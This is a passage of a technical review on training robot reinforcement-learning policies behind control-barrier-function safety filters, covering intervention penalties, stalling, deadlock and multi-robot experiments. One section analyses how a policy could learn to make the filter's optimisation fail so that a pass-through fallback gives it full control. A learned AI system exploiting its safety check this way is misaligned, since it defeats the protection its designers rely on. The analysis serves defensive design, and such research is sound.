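Without discounting, crossing at $p = 0.07$ would incur penalties of 4.3 and earn a reward of 10. With discounting, waiting gives the higher return because the penalties come before the goal reward and are discounted less. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 raises the break-even penalty to 0.15.

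A good objection to this example is that the policy could request exactly the action that the filter would have returned, so the robot would move in the same way without incurring a penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accordingly argue that an optimal policy never proposes an action that the filter corrects, but they add that the penalty's weight still affects what the policy learns in practice.

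Exploration noise is one reason a policy learns to stall. Suppose a policy requests exactly the highest speed the filter allows, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. Half of its requests exceed the limit, and the average squared correction is 0.125. The penalty per step is then 0.05 with a weight of $w = 0.4$ and 0.07 with $w = 0.56$. The policy can reduce this penalty by requesting less than the limit or by staying out of the busy area, but both slow it down.

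Several experiments show that the penalty's weight matters. In Markgraf and colleagues' tests, large weights made the pendulum policy significantly worse when the filter was part of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) varied the penalty for a simulated running robot and found that larger penalties made the deployed policy safer but lowered its return, though a lower return does not mean that the robot stood still. *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains robot hands with human corrections, limits the number of penalized interventions per episode so that the penalties do not dominate the task reward.

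### Experiments with teams of robots

The most direct evidence on stalling comes from *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), which presents a method for training robots behind a filter and then removing it. The paper compares this method with *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier one designed for a single robot. CBF-RL combines a filter during training with rewards for respecting the barrier condition. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter at deployment.

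Gadipudi and colleagues simulated disc-shaped robots with a radius of 15 centimetres in a 10-by-10-metre arena. The robots start on a circle, each with its goal on the opposite side, so all their paths cross among the obstacles in the middle. During training, a central filter corrects the actions of the whole team. The robots control their velocity in some tests and their acceleration in others.

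For their multi-agent version of CBF-RL, they added the following term to each robot's reward:

$$w\Big[\sum_c \frac{\min(a_c^\top u - b_c,\,0)}{s_c\,u_{\max}} + e^{-\|u - u^*\|^2/\sigma^2} - 1\Big].$$

Here $u$ is the requested action and $u^*$ the filtered one. The sum penalizes the robot for each barrier condition $a_c^\top u \ge b_c$ that its request violates, with $s_c$ as a scaling factor. The rest is an intervention penalty that grows with the correction but never exceeds $w$. They used $w = 3$ and set $\sigma$ to a quarter of the maximum input $u_{\max}$.

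The table shows how this version performed after the filter was removed. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, then the percentage of robots that reached their goals. With local observation, a robot senses only what is within 2.5 or 3 metres.

| Robots / obstacles | Observation | Velocity control | Acceleration control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 | full | 0.3 / 99.3 | 4.0 / 97.3 |
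| 1 / 4 | local | 0.0 / 99.3 | 2.7 / 99.0 |
| 3 / 2 | full | 3.3 / 94.3 | 23.7 / 100 |
| 3 / 2 | local | 5.7 / 37.7 | 22.7 / 99.3 |
| 3 / 4 | full | 20.7 / 0.2 | 67.3 / 12.4 |
| 3 / 4 | local | 4.7 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 11.4 |

The method works for one robot but fails for three robots among four obstacles. Even with the training filter on, the three robots reached only 0 to 13% of their goals, so removing the filter did not cause the low goal rate.

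A second set of tests helps locate the cause. These policies all control acceleration, use local observation, and were trained with three robots and four obstacles. They were again tested without a filter.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision | Robots reaching their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 98.3% | 100% |
| SAC with the barrier and intervention rewards | 44.0% | 11.4% |
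| SAC with distillation | 0% | 95.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 93.4% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% |

SAC is an actor-critic algorithm that also rewards randomness in the policy's actions. IQL evaluates only actions that the robots executed, which avoids aliasing. Distillation trains the policy to copy the filter's outputs, including at artificial states close to a collision.

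The first two rows differ only in the reward. Adding the barrier and intervention terms reduced the share of robots that reached their goals from 100% to 11.4%, which suggests that these terms caused the drop. Aliasing affects both rows, so it cannot explain the difference. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the collisions to aliasing, because a learner that never experiences the consequences of an unsafe request can overvalue it.

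The comparison is imperfect because robots that drive through obstacles and each other reach their goals easily. Gadipudi and colleagues do not report how SAC performs with the filter on, when it might deadlock. They report that the filter itself reaches 95% of goals in these scenes, which suggests that deadlock explains little. But the reference controller they use to query the filter has a sideways component designed to prevent deadlock. If the 95% comes from that controller, a policy that heads straight for its goal could do worse.

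### Did the robots learn to wait?

The barrier reward that Gadipudi and colleagues define penalizes a robot only for requests that violate a barrier condition, so a robot that approaches a constraint slowly enough receives no penalty. They nevertheless explain the low goal rate by saying that the reward penalizes approaching any constraint, and that every route through a crowded crossing approaches one.

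Staying within the limit is harder in a team. Suppose the condition allows two robots to close the gap between them at 2 m/s in total. The speed one robot can request without being corrected then falls from 2 m/s to zero as the other's request rises from zero to 2 m/s. A robot that cannot predict its neighbour's request can be sure of avoiding a correction only by standing still. Gadipudi and colleagues prove the related result that a robot cannot always reproduce the central filter's output if it cannot infer its neighbour's request from its own observations.

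The size of the rewards also matters, because a robot that waits loses almost nothing except the reward for reaching its goal. That reward is between 300 and 450, depending on how quickly the robot arrives. The total discounted reward for progress is almost the same whether the robot arrives or stands still for the whole episode. The penalty of 20 for running out of time comes after 1,000 steps, when the discount has reduced it to about 0.001.

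A robot that arrives after 200 steps receives a goal reward of 420, or about 56 after discounting. If it is penalized from step 80 to step 140, as in the earlier example, waiting is better than crossing when the penalties exceed 2.7 per step. The intervention penalty alone reaches that level when the filter changes the requested input by about 39% of the maximum, and violated barrier conditions add further penalties. Waiting can therefore be better for a robot that still triggers large corrections throughout the crossing, but not for one that has learned to cross smoothly.

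An audit of the velocity-controlled policies supports the idea that the robots avoided the crossing instead of learning to negotiate it. On a test set rich in near-collision states, the CBF-RL policy violated the filter's conditions about as much as plain SAC, by 0.81 m/s compared with 0.78. In the states it visited, its violation was 0.04 m/s, compared with 0.13 for SAC. These figures come from one training run each.

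The acceleration-controlled robots fit this explanation less well. They collided in 44 to 67% of episodes after the filter was removed, which robots waiting in open space would not do. Some of them may have been pushing against the filter during training. Gadipudi and colleagues do not report the nominal actions or where the robots came to rest, so the experiments show that the robots failed to reach their goals but not that they had all learned to stand still.

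The baseline has limits too. It uses a multi-agent version of SAC to reimplement a method that Yang and colleagues designed for one robot and trained with a different algorithm. Gadipudi and colleagues chose the weight from 0.3, 1 and 3 using a single training run for each control type, and kept the value with the fewest collisions. This can favour stalling, because a robot that stays still rarely collides with anything. They do not report goal rates for the smaller weights, which might have given a better balance between avoiding collisions and reaching goals. The results are therefore evidence against this reward at this weight in crowded scenes, but not against barrier rewards in general.

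Their own method, which combines IQL with distillation, had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with local observation. It also controlled groups of three and five small quadrotors without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every quadrotor reached its goal without contact. In simulation, however, robots failed to reach 4 to 6% of goals because some waited in front of narrow gaps between obstacles. Putting less weight on copying the filter raised the share of robots that reached their goals from 93.4 to 97.9%, with no collisions among three robots. Among 16 robots, the same change raised the share of episodes with a collision from 7 to 36%.

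### The incentive to make the program fail

A policy can also learn to seek states where the quadratic program has no solution. This can happen when the fallback sends the nominal action to the motors, because the policy then has full control.

Suppose the robot reaches its goal at step $T$ with the filter working and at an earlier step $T_f$ if the program fails. Let $G$ be the goal reward, $q$ the probability of a collision after the failure, $C$ its cost and $T_c$ the step at which it happens. Let $P$ be the discounted intervention penalties with the filter working and $F$ any discounted penalty for the failure itself. Causing a failure pays if

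$$(1-q)\,G\,\gamma^{T_f} - q\,C\,\gamma^{T_c} - F > \max\big(0,\ G\,\gamma^{T} - P\big).$$

The zero on the right is the value of waiting. In the earlier crossing, suppose a failure lets the robot arrive at step 150 instead of 200, while a collision would happen at step 100 and carry a penalty of 10. With no other penalties, causing the failure has a higher expected return than waiting if the collision probability is below 15%.

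An intervention penalty makes the problem worse. If the nominal action passes through unchanged when the filter fails, the requested and executed actions are the same, so the policy receives no penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 per step for the filtered crossing, causing a failure gives the policy a higher expected return than its best alternative if the collision probability is below 32%. At 0.07 the limit rises to 38%, because the best alternative is now to wait rather than to cross under the filter. The designer can counter this with a separate penalty $F$ for solver failures.

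The policy must also be able to reach such a state, and this can be easy. The braking car with $\alpha = 1$ only has to approach an obstacle slightly faster than 16.3 m/s. A policy could then replace firm braking with no braking. If it kept its speed, the required braking would continue to rise and the program would remain infeasible. The incentive is strongest where the clearance is large, because the car can then enter an infeasible state with little risk of collision.

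Other fallbacks reduce or remove this incentive. With an emergency stop, the policy gains from a failure only when stopping is itself useful. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a learned fallback policy takes over when the filter finds no certified action, so the task policy does not gain control by making the search fail. The convergence proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* assumes that the filter prevents all violations, which does not hold if the fallback lets unsafe actions through.

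None of the studies discussed here documents a policy that learned to cause infeasibility. The closest evidence is Rahmadiansah's quadrotor, which tracked its path best in the run where the optimization program failed. Its controller was fixed, but training that rewarded only tracking would have favored such failures.

A direct test would be to train the same policy twice, once with a fallback that passes the nominal action through and once with a fallback that brakes, and count solver failures during training. If failures became more frequent only with the pass-through fallback, and the policy's return rose with them, the policy would probably have learned to exploit them.

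## Whether the policy must be taught the constraint

A designer who trains a policy behind a filter has to decide whether the reward should account for the filter. One view is that the filter is part of the environment, like friction or a wall, and the policy should maximize only the task reward. The opposing view is that such a policy keeps outputting actions the filter will reject and is unsafe without the filter, so it needs a signal about the constraint, such as a penalty when the filter intervenes. The multi-agent version of CBF-RL included such a signal, and most of its robots failed to cross a crowded arena, so the choice can affect progress as well as safety.

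### The separation theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* supports the first view with a theorem. Let $\Omega$ be the largest set of safe states that a suitable policy never has to leave, and let $A(x)$ contain the actions that keep the system in $\Omega$ whatever random disturbance follows. A perfect filter $\varphi$ has two properties at every state $x$ in $\Omega$:

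$$\varphi(x,u) \in A(x) \ \text{ for every request } u, \qquad \varphi(x,u) = u \ \text{ for every } u \in A(x).$$

It never executes an unsafe action and never changes a safe one.

The theorem has three parts. First, the system stays in $\Omega$ throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. Second, an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments with fixed rules and bounded, discounted rewards also converges behind the filter. Third, if a policy's return behind the filter is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then its return with the filter still on is also within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never violates the constraint.

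The third part follows from the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable return $V(x)$ from each state. Behind the filter it reads

$$V(x) = \sup_{u}\Big\{ r\big(x,\varphi(x,u)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\big]\Big\},$$

where the next state $x'$ results from the executed action $\varphi(x,u)$. As $u$ runs through all requests, $\varphi(x,u)$ runs through exactly the actions in $A(x)$. The equation is therefore the same as for a learner that may choose only safe actions, and it has a single bounded solution because $\gamma$ is below one.

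### Which assumptions survive a filter failure

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, episodes that start in $\Omega$, bounded rewards, and a filter and environment whose rules do not change over time. Convergence also requires the algorithm's own conditions, including sufficient exploration, to hold with the filter in place. The table shows whether the relevant assumptions hold in three situations.

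| Assumption | Program without a solution | Over-restrictive filter | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every executed action is safe | fails unless the fallback is safe | holds | holds |
| Safe requests pass unchanged | fails under an emergency stop | fails | can hold |
| Episodes start in Ω | holds, but does not ensure a solution | holds | holds |
| Rules do not change over time | holds if the fallback has no memory | holds | fails for robots that learn separately |
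| Exploration is sufficient | fails if the robot stops for good | can hold for the permitted actions | fails in practice |

The braking car at 20 metres and 15 m/s is in $\Omega$ because it can still stop, yet its program with $\alpha = 1$ has no solution. If the fallback passes the nominal action through, the car can leave $\Omega$ and the theorem no longer applies. An emergency stop keeps this car safe, but it overrides gentler braking that would still have been safe for a moment. A fallback that continues an old plan adds memory, so the same state and request can lead to different outcomes. Including the plan in the state restores the assumption that the state and request determine the outcome, but it gives the policy more to learn.

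Over-restriction is less harmful than it appears from the table, because the proof also holds for an imperfect filter. Let $F(x)$ be the set of actions that satisfy the constraints of a CBF-QP. If the QP always has a solution, it maps every requested action into $F(x)$ and leaves those already in $F(x)$ unchanged. By the same argument, the learner can then reach the best return available within $F(x)$.

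Training a policy cannot recover behaviour that the filter excludes. Suppose the robot from the first section must approach the wall until its margin shrinks from 2 metres to 10 centimetres. At its full speed of 1 m/s, this would take 1.9 seconds. But the barrier condition caps its speed at $0.5h$, so even the best policy needs $2\ln 20 \approx 6.0$ seconds.

A perfect filter can still deadlock, because the definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. In front of the flat-faced block, the filter may reduce a request to move forward to zero while permitting every step of a detour. The best policy used with the filter takes the detour, so the optimality result still holds.

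That policy is hard to find. With the exploration noise assumed earlier, the robot would be far enough to the side in fewer than one step in $10^{45}$. The noise gives every position a positive probability, which may be enough for a convergence proof, but no real training run is long enough for the robot to reach the positions it needs.

### Tests with the task reward alone

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* includes experiments on two tasks with a simulated two-wheeled robot from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one, the robot drives to a goal among four pillars inside a square wall. In the other, it circles as fast as it can without crossing the wall. Each method had five training runs.

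The tests used two learned filters, one of which relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the state was safe. The other simulated the requested action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepted the action if the robot nearly stopped without a violation. Only the simulation-based filter prevented all violations during training. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of soft actor-critic without a filter. On the circling task, the simulation-based filter led to a significantly higher return, probably because the robot spent less of its training crashing into the wall.

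These results count against the claim that filtering must make a policy worse, but they provide less evidence about the failures in this report. Both filters replaced a rejected action with the fallback action, so there was no quadratic program to become infeasible. In the first task, the shortest path to the goal was often clear of obstacles. None of the experiments included an intervention penalty, so they cannot show whether one would have helped.

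### Why a penalty need not change the best policy

An intervention penalty of any weight leaves the best achievable return unchanged, because the policy can avoid the penalty by requesting the action the filter would output. The penalty only favours that request over others that the filter would correct to produce the same motion.

In the theorem's exact setting, the two views agree on how well the robot can perform. They differ on what a policy learns from limited, noisy experience. As the previous section showed, exploration noise can trigger enough penalties to make waiting look better than crossing, and a robot in a team may not know which of its requests the filter will accept. The views also differ on how important it is for the policy to behave well when the filter fails.

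### A quadrotor that depended on its filter

In 2024, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to training: using the filter to correct the policy's actions, penalizing corrections in the reward, and starting every episode in a state where the filter could find a solution. Their predictive filter planned 20 steps ahead and had slack in the state constraints.

A simulated quadrotor had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so it could not track the path perfectly and stay safe. Using all three changes together gave a higher return than any other combination of them. The table compares results for different penalty weights, with all three changes in use, against those of two policies trained without a filter. The highest possible return is 250.

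| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| All three changes, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| All three changes, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the returns differed by less than their spread of about 14 to 17 points across training runs and starting states. With the filter off, the lightly penalized policies could hardly track the path. The policies with weights of 10 and 100 kept almost the same average return, although they still violated some constraints.

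If the program has no solution and the fallback sends the nominal action to the motors, the policy flies without the filter, as in the right-hand column. A policy trained with a weight of 0.1 would take over in a difficult state after learning to rely on the filter for much of the flying. One trained with a weight of 10 would be far better prepared, although its average return with the filter was 3.4 points below the best. This preparation matters less if the fallback is an emergency stop or a certified backup, because the policy's requested action then has no effect.

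The filter also reduced the number of training steps needed. The fastest version with all three changes reached 80% of its final return in a seventh as many steps as the fastest version without a filter, although each step took about five times as long to compute. On a real quadrotor, the best policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for a policy trained with a penalty for violations and 264 for one trained with neither.

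The task is a weak test for stalling because the reference point keeps moving and the quadrotor earns reward for staying close to it. A quadrotor that waited would lose reward almost immediately, while a robot that earns most of its reward on arrival would lose much less by waiting.

### Filtering in the environment or in the policy

The designer can also teach the policy the constraint without changing the reward, by making the filter the last layer of the policy and differentiating through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment.

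Some algorithms make identical updates whether the filter belongs to the policy or to the environment. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), for example, learns the value of states rather than of actions, and updates the policy using the probability of the requested action and the rewards and states that follow. These quantities are the same in both cases. The choice matters for algorithms such as twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), which improve the policy by following the slope of an action's estimated value. Differentiating through the filter removes part of that slope, which caused the failed training runs described earlier.

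Markgraf and colleagues compare two remedies for the differentiated version. One adds the squared correction at the current step directly to the policy's training loss, which pulls an unsafe request towards the boundary of the permitted set, but no further. The other trains a second critic to predict all future corrections, with later ones discounted. It can draw the request into the interior of the set if actions near the boundary tend to lead to more corrections later.

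Both remedies improved the returns of the differentiated version on all four tasks. The second critic did better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building's energy system, while the simpler loss did better on the navigation task. On every task, at least one of them matched or outperformed a filter in the environment with an intervention penalty. Training took 3 to 12 times as long as with the filter in the environment.

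The navigation results are the most relevant to stalling, because the shortest path to the goal runs close to obstacles. There, every signal about the constraint that the team tried slightly reduced A2C's return. The penalty significantly improved A2C's return on the pendulum and the quadrotor, where the goal lies well inside the safe set and the task already leads the policy away from the boundary. These results use the best of four weights on each task, so an untuned penalty could do worse.

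### CBF-RL on a single robot

The original CBF-RL of Yang and colleagues prepares a single robot to operate without its training filter. If there is one condition $a^\top u \ge b$ and no input limits, the filter's correction has a closed form:

$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} + \frac{\max(0,\; b - a^\top u_{\text{nom}})}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

A simulator can evaluate this formula without a solver, so filtering many simulated robots at once takes little compute. The formula also gives a solution whenever $a$ is not zero, which avoids the conflicts between constraints and input limits that make larger programs infeasible.

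Yang and colleagues report safer exploration and faster convergence in simulated navigation tasks. The Unitree G1 humanoid described earlier shows that a policy can learn a constraint well enough to act on it in the real world. It does not show whether a policy can do the same in a crowd, where the constraint depends on other robots' requests.

### Rewards that look as far as the stopping point

A signal about the constraint can also come too late to be useful. Xu and colleagues compared three safety rewards for connected vehicles, training ten policies with each and using no filter. The first penalized a short time to collision, the second penalized violations of the one-step barrier condition, and the third used the condition behind the Backup-Horizon CBF. For each constraint, the third reward computes

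$$\mu = B(x_{k+1}) - (1-\lambda)\max\big(B(x_k),\,0\big),$$

where $B$ is the backup value, the smallest margin if every vehicle starts to brake now. A negative $\mu$ brings a penalty, up to a fixed limit.

At a constant 15 m/s, the car in the braking example covers 1.5 metres per step and needs 19.5 metres to stop. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the one-step reward penalizes it for holding its speed only when the obstacle is less than 9 metres away, which is too close to stop in time. The backup-horizon reward starts penalizing the same behaviour at 27 metres, when the car can still stop.

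The table shows how the trained policies drove without a filter, on the map used in training and on another map.

| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Vehicles reaching their goal per second, training map | Collisions per km, other map | Vehicles reaching their goal per second, other map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| One-step condition | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
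| Backup horizon | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

The policies with the backup-horizon reward drove more slowly in training, at 38 to 40% of the speed limit compared with 47 to 51% for the others. About as many vehicles still reached their goals, probably in part because fewer crashed on the way, so the policies did not become safer by waiting indefinitely. A barrier reward therefore need not cause stalling. However, the task reward for all three groups of policies included a penalty for deadlocks, which may have prevented stalling that the safety reward would otherwise have encouraged.

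Even training with the best reward left 0.59 collisions per kilometre on the other map, so a policy that has learned the constraint on one road layout still needs a filter on a different one.

### Fine-tuning with the filter on

Xu and colleagues then took ten unsafe policies and continued their training with the Backup-Horizon CBF active, once on each map. At every step, an intervention penalty reduced a vehicle's reward by

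$$3\,\Delta t\left(\frac{|a - a_{\text{nom}}|}{v_{\max}} + \frac{|\omega - \omega_{\text{nom}}|}{\delta_{\max}}\right),$$

where $a$ is the acceleration, $\omega$ the steering rate, and $v_{\max}$ and $\delta_{\max}$ the largest speed and steering angle. If the policy requests 3 m/s² and the filter brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the penalty is about 0.19.

No collisions occurred during this training. When the policies were tested without the filter, their collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, and the rate at which vehicles reached their goals rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second. Fine-tuning with the time-to-collision reward but no filter still left 0.59 collisions per kilometre. When the filter was on, it changed 6.1% of actions, down from 13.7%, and fallbacks to the braking manoeuvre dropped from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 vehicle-steps.

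This is the best evidence here that a policy can learn from interventions without stalling. It does not show that the penalty was responsible, because no policies were trained with the filter but without the penalty. Still, without the penalty it would be hard to explain why collisions fell even when the filter was removed, since the filter prevents the policy from experiencing the consequences of unsafe requests. The rise in throughput is easier to explain, because vehicles that do not crash reach their goals.

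It is also unclear whether fine-tuning helped traffic with the filter on, because Xu and colleagues give no figure for the fine-tuned policies in that setting. In the earlier tests, before fine-tuning, the same ten policies had reached 1.20 vehicles per second with the filter. After fine-tuning, they reached 1.02 without it and rarely collided, which suggests that they may have become more cautious than the filter required. If so, teaching the policy the constraint made it safer alone but slower with the filter, which is how a designer would use it.

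### Adjusting the filter together with the controller

Both views treat the filter as fixed. Chen and colleagues instead adjust the nominal controller and the filter together and evaluate the behavior of the combined system. This targets deadlock directly, because whether the robot gets trapped depends on both the controller and the filter.

At the disc described earlier, lowering the strength $\kappa$ of the policy's sideways correction from 6 to 3 is enough to turn the attracting trap into a saddle.

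At the flat-faced block, no positive $\kappa$ removes the trap, but a change to the filter does. Suppose the filter minimizes $(u - u_{\text{nom}})^\top G\,(u - u_{\text{nom}})$ instead of the ordinary squared distance, with

$$G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The correction at the face now points along $(1,\, 0.5)$ instead of $(1,\, 0)$. For a robot against the face at $x = 4$, the filter adds the velocity $(4, 2)$, and the sideways motion becomes

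$$\dot y = 2 - y.$$

The robot heads for $y = 2$, but the flat part of the face ends at $y = 1.5$, so it slides round the corner and continues to the goal. One undesired equilibrium remains, a saddle on the opposite corner. For topological reasons, every continuous control law without memory has at least one such equilibrium.

The matrix $G$ appears only in the objective, so changing it affects neither the safe set nor whether the hard program has a solution. An optimizer that could also change the barrier function or its gain would need separate checks on the safe set and on feasibility. The new filter makes slightly larger corrections than necessary, which an intervention penalty would discourage, so minimizing the filter's interventions can conflict with avoiding deadlock.

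For a learned policy, this approach still requires training data that reveal the trap. If every training run started where the path to the goal was clear, the optimizer would get no signal to change $G$. A choice that works for one block could also steer the robot into a dead end elsewhere, so it may be better to have a planner decide which way to turn.

### An experiment that could decide

Pizarro Bejarano et al. and Markgraf et al. both varied the penalty while keeping the filter in place, but mainly reported returns. A return combines progress and delay in one number, so it can't show whether a robot is being cautious or has stopped attempting the task. A better experiment would vary only the signal about the constraint and keep the robots, filter, task reward and amount of training the same.

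One group of policies would receive the task reward alone. Others would also receive an intervention penalty at several weights, or a barrier reward. In another group, the penalty would fade to zero before training ended. If that group learned to cross and kept crossing, the penalty would be useful as a temporary aid even if a permanent one caused stalling. The task reward should contain no separate deadlock penalty, or the experiment should test each signal with and without that penalty.

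The scenes should include the roundabout, where trained policies already do well, and the crossing with three robots and four obstacles, where the multi-agent CBF-RL policies did not. Each scene needs two filters, one with guaranteed feasibility and one ordinary CBF-QP that brakes when it has no solution. At least ten training runs per group would show whether a difference exceeds the variation between runs. The experimenters should choose the penalty weight on separate scenes, by the number of goals reached with the filter on.

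For every group, they should report these results together:

- the share of robots that reach their goals within a time limit;
- the time robots spend at rest short of their goals, divided by whether the nominal action requests motion;
- the number of steps at which the program has no solution, and what the fallback then does.

Collisions that occur with the filter removed belong in a separate column, because they measure how well the policy has learned the constraint, and a designer who keeps the filter on may not need the policy to learn it.

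If robots trained on the task reward alone reached as many goals as those trained with the penalty, with no more waiting or filter failures, the penalty would be unnecessary for a robot that always runs its filter. If they often came to rest while still requesting motion, and adding the penalty got them to their goals, the policy would have needed the penalty to find a way out of deadlock. If the penalty reduced filter failures but increased the time robots spent requesting no motion, it would have replaced those failures with stalling.
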